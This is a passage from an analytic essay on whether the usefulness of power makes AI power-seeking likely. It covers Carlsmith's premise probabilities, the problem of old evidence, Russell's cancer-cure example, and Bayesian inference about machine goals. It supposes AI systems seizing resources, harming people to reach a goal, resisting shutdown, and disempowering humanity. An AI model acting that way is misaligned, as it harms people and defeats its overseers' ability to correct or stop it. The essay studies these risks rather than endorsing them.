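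We would also have to believe that a superhuman agent that wanted power as a means would be dangerous. Tarsney gives three possible reasons. Its success might leave humanity powerless, it might use its power for a final goal that was catastrophic for people, or its best methods of getting power might themselves be catastrophic. We would still need a separate reason to expect the agent to seek power, which could come from instrumental convergence or from something else, such as the possibility that training makes it want power for its own sake.

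Carlsmith's figures show how an argument can depend on a claim that adds little to its uncertainty. In 2021 he assigned a probability to each of his six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives 5.1 per cent, which he rounded to 5. The last column below shows what the product would be if one premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

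| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning systems that understand power | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways | 65% | 7.9% |
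| This scales up until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 12.8% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

He warned that these numbers were unstable. With low and high estimates for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures there for the separate premises.

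The usefulness of power is not on the list, and Carlsmith's doubts about the third and fourth premises, which it supports, have other sources. He gives the third only 40 per cent because he is unsure how hard it will be to build systems that don't seek power in the situations they actually encounter. He thinks training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot. He doubts the fourth partly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. On the fifth, he counts a trillion dollars of damage as "high-impact", but that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the disempowerment of everyone.

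If Carlsmith had added the usefulness of power as a seventh premise, with a probability of 99 per cent, and changed nothing else, his total would have fallen only from 5.14 to 5.09 per cent. If he discovered instead that power was useless for most goals, he might cut the third premise to 10 per cent and the fourth to 20 per cent, to use illustrative figures, and his total would fall to 0.4 per cent. So becoming certain that power is useful could raise his estimate by at most about 0.05 percentage points, far less than the drop of more than 4.5 points that could follow from learning that it isn't.

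Other people who have put numbers on these premises also disagree mainly about other things. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the risk at 3 per cent, then revised it to about 4 because he had set the probability of the fourth premise too low. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith mainly to being more optimistic about possible remedies. Nate Soares, who helped build the model of the divided universe, put the risk above 77 per cent. He expected advanced systems to arrive much sooner and people to respond badly to warnings.

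In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with very good records of prediction, estimated probabilities for the same premises. They gave the first three 80, 90 and 58 per cent, which were higher than Carlsmith's figures, and the last three 25, 5 and 40 per cent, which were much lower. Their overall estimate was 1 per cent. They disagreed with Carlsmith most about what deployed systems would do, whether the damage would spread to everyone, and how bad that would be.

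### Learning what follows from an old belief

The bound limits what the engineer can learn from becoming certain of the weak thesis, but not what she can learn by working out its consequences, which she may never have done. Philosophers of science encountered this distinction when they tried to explain how a well-known fact can support a new theory.

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that scientists often argue for new theories from facts that everyone already knows. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained why the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was shifting in a way that Newton's theory couldn't account for. Astronomers had established this shift more than half a century earlier, so its probability in 1915 was already 1, or very close to it. Conditionalising on something certain doesn't change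 the probability of anything else. It seems to follow, absurdly, that Mercury's orbit couldn't have supported Einstein's theory.

This is known as the problem of old evidence. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), found two puzzles in it. One is why physicists today still call Mercury's orbit good evidence for Einstein's theory, although hearing about it again makes none of them more confident. Garber thought we could explain this by saying that the orbit counts as evidence if discovering it would have raised their confidence in the theory, had they not already known about it.

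The other puzzle is why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, and we can't explain that by describing what would have happened. Garber's answer was that Einstein had learned that his equations implied Mercury's orbit. If he had designed the equations to fit the orbit from the start, he would have had nothing to discover, and the fit wouldn't have made him more confident.

The standard theory cannot account for this kind of learning, because it requires a rational person to be certain of every logical and mathematical truth. Garber found it absurd that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million would make a person irrational, when not knowing how many books are in the Library of Congress would not. He proposed that a rational person could be unsure whether one claim implies another, and could conditionalise on learning that it does. This means changing the usual standard of coherence.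 Philosophers still dispute whether the proposal works (see Colin Howson's 2017 paper *Putting on the Garber Style? Better Not*), but people do learn what their beliefs imply, whatever the right theory is.

The engineer could learn something in this way too. Her machine answers customers' letters, and she has never connected it with the weak thesis. Let *L* be the claim that her existing beliefs about resources and this machine imply that more computing power would help it answer letters. She gives *L* a probability of 50 per cent. She thinks there is an 18 per cent chance that the machine will try to get more computing power if *L* is true, and a 2 per cent chance if *L* is false, so her overall figure is 10 per cent, as before. When a colleague takes her through the reasoning, she becomes certain of *L* and her figure rises to 18 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about the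 machine and her confidence in the weak thesis has not changed.

This is consistent with the bound, which applies to *L* as to any other claim. She began with only 50 per cent confidence in *L*, so learning it could have raised her figure to as much as 20 per cent.

Omohundro's audience in Memphis may have been in a similar position. They all knew that a robot can't play chess while switched off, but some of them may never have noticed that this gives a chess robot a reason to resist being switched off. Someone who noticed it years ago learns nothing new from the argument, so it will seem trivial to them.

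Working out consequences can also make people less worried. A reader who had assumed that an AI will pursue whatever is useful to its goals would learn from Gallow that usefulness doesn't guarantee pursuit, and should lower any forecasts that depended on that assumption. Similarly, the engineer's figure would have dropped from 10 to 2 per cent if she had found that *L* was false.

### Harmless goals and harmful means

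The weak thesis is most useful against the argument that a machine with a harmless final goal will have no reason to do anything harmful. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives a counterexample, which Thorstad quotes. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure. The goal is admirable, but it gives the system a reason to use people's bodies as a resource.

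Someone who accepts the weak thesis can't dismiss this story just because the machine's goal is harmless, but she still has no proof that such a machine would do harm. If we learn that a thermometer has been stuck at 20 degrees for a week, we lose our reason to think the room is at 20 degrees, but we don't learn that it is at any other temperature. To find out whether the cancer machine is dangerous, we would still have to ask about its abilities, its alternatives and whatever else it values.

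Thorstad thinks Russell's example depends on an outdated picture of how machines receive their goals. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its first reply listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, the reply was that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering, not to cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad concludes that we can't simply assume that a superintelligent agent would understand instructions or morality as crudely as the machine in Russell's story.

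Even if GPT-4o's explanation for refusing is accurate, it refused because it had values besides finding a quick cure. Those values, rather than the harmlessness of its assigned goal, made it safe. Thorstad's experiment is therefore compatible with the lesson of Russell's story, that designers shouldn't rely on a harmless goal alone.

The same lesson applies to the company with the letter-answering machine. If its managers say that the machine is safe because it only wants to answer letters, the engineer can reply that this is a bad reason. They may have better reasons, such as that the machine can't buy anything, or that they have tested it thoroughly and found that it stays within its limits. Tarsney makes a similar point about default tendencies. If agents with most goals tend to seek something, and it is hard to train this tendency out of them, then before deploying a machine we shouldn't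 be extremely confident that it won't seek that thing.

### What we learn when a machine takes resources

The weak thesis also affects how we should interpret what machines do. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative, not estimates of how real systems behave.

Suppose a machine has one of ten possible goals, all equally likely. Nine of them, such as answering letters or proving theorems, favour taking some free computing power. The tenth is to use as little electricity as possible, which favours leaving it alone. The machine is rational and does whatever its goal favours. If researchers see it take the computing power, they can rule out the tenth goal, but the probability of each of the other nine rises only from 10 to 11.1 per cent. If they see it leave the computing power alone, they know that it has the tenth goal.

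So taking useful things is poor evidence about what an agent ultimately wants. If one of the nine goals is the one its designers intended and another is to take over the laboratory, each now has a probability of 11.1 per cent, and the researchers have no more reason than before to favour one over the other. It would be a mistake either to infer a sinister goal from the behaviour alone or to feel reassured by it, because a sinister goal and an innocent one would explain it equally well.

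If the machine is sometimes irrational, leaving the resource alone is weaker evidence about its goal. Suppose it takes the computing power 90 per cent of the time if it has one of the nine goals, and 20 per cent of the time if it has the tenth. When it abstains, the probability that it has the tenth goal rises to only about 47 per cent, because a machine with one of the other nine might also have failed to take the computing power.

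We can learn more about an agent's goals from seeing it acquire a resource if the resource is hard to get. Carlsmith observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, but that it makes little sense for most of them to devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company. We learn almost nothing about a woman's goals from seeing her cross the street for the cheque, but a good deal from seeing her give up her evenings for twenty years to build the company. Similarly, if the computing power were so hard to get that only three of the ten goals justified taking it, seeing a rational machine take it would raise the probability of each of the three from 10 to 33.3 per cent.

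How much of a resource an agent takes can also show whether it wants the resource for its own sake. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well as the chests, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. An observer who saw it pick up one key couldn't have told whether it wanted the key for its own sake or to open a chest. But if each key opens one chest, an agent that only wants to open five chests has no use for a sixth key.

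Seeing a machine take resources can still be good evidence that it has goals. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that a machine pursues goals and that it merely follows habits. The probability that it would take free computing power is 0.9 if it has goals and 0.3 if it follows habits, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the machine takes the computing power, the odds that it has goals move from 1:1 to 3:1, and the researchers' confidence rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If they had started at 10 per cent, it would have risen to 25.

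The figure of 0.9 comes from the previous example, in which nine of the ten possible goals favoured taking the computing power. If only three of the ten had favoured it, a machine with goals would have taken it with a probability of 0.3, the same as a machine with habits, and the researchers would have learned nothing. Even if they have accepted the weak thesis for years, they still need it to interpret the new observation.

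The other figure, 0.3, is harder to justify. A system that imitates human programmers might rent extra servers because programmers often do. If it did so 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and seeing it take the computing power would be no evidence that it had goals. To separate the two explanations, researchers could also offer the system computing power that was useless to it, much as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with their office shortcuts. Suppose a system with goals would refuse the useless offer 90 per cent of the time, but the imitator would accept it as often as the useful one. If the two choices are otherwise independent, the probability of taking the useful offer and refusing the useless one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the system with goals and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the imitator. The likelihood ratio is now 9, which raises a 50 per cent probability that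 the system has goals to 90 per cent.

Evidence that a machine has goals can then change what we expect it to do next. Suppose that machines with goals resist being switched off half the time, and machines with habits resist 5 per cent of the time. If the researchers think the machine is equally likely to have goals or habits, they should put the chance of resistance at 27.5 per cent. Once they are 75 per cent confident that it has goals, they should raise that to about 39 per cent. They would have raised the forecast because of an observation about something other than shutdown, without learning what the machine wants.

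### What sceptics and defenders can each claim

Sceptics are right that the weak thesis isn't enough to support a forecast of catastrophe. If someone is 99 per cent sure of it and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, becoming certain of it can't raise her estimate above 5.1 per cent. Even if she works out its consequences, she will need the catastrophic pursuit claim, or something like it, to get from the usefulness of resources to the disempowerment of humanity. Tarsney, who defends a version of instrumental convergence, aims only to partially vindicate one premise of the argument for catastrophic risk, and he says he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument.

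Defenders can accept all of this and still hold that the thesis is useful. The engineer used it to show her managers that they had given a bad reason for thinking their machine was safe. The researchers used it to work out what they could learn from seeing a machine take computing power. Neither use required anyone to doubt the thesis beforehand or to treat it as a forecast.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk looked for the questions whose answers would most affect their views. The worried group's questions tended to be about alignment, the problem of giving machines the goals we intend, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Such a demonstration could reasonably change a sceptic's view a lot, because it would be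 evidence about what machines do. But she would still need to ask which goals could have produced the behaviour, and if the weak thesis is true, those goals may include some very ordinary ones.
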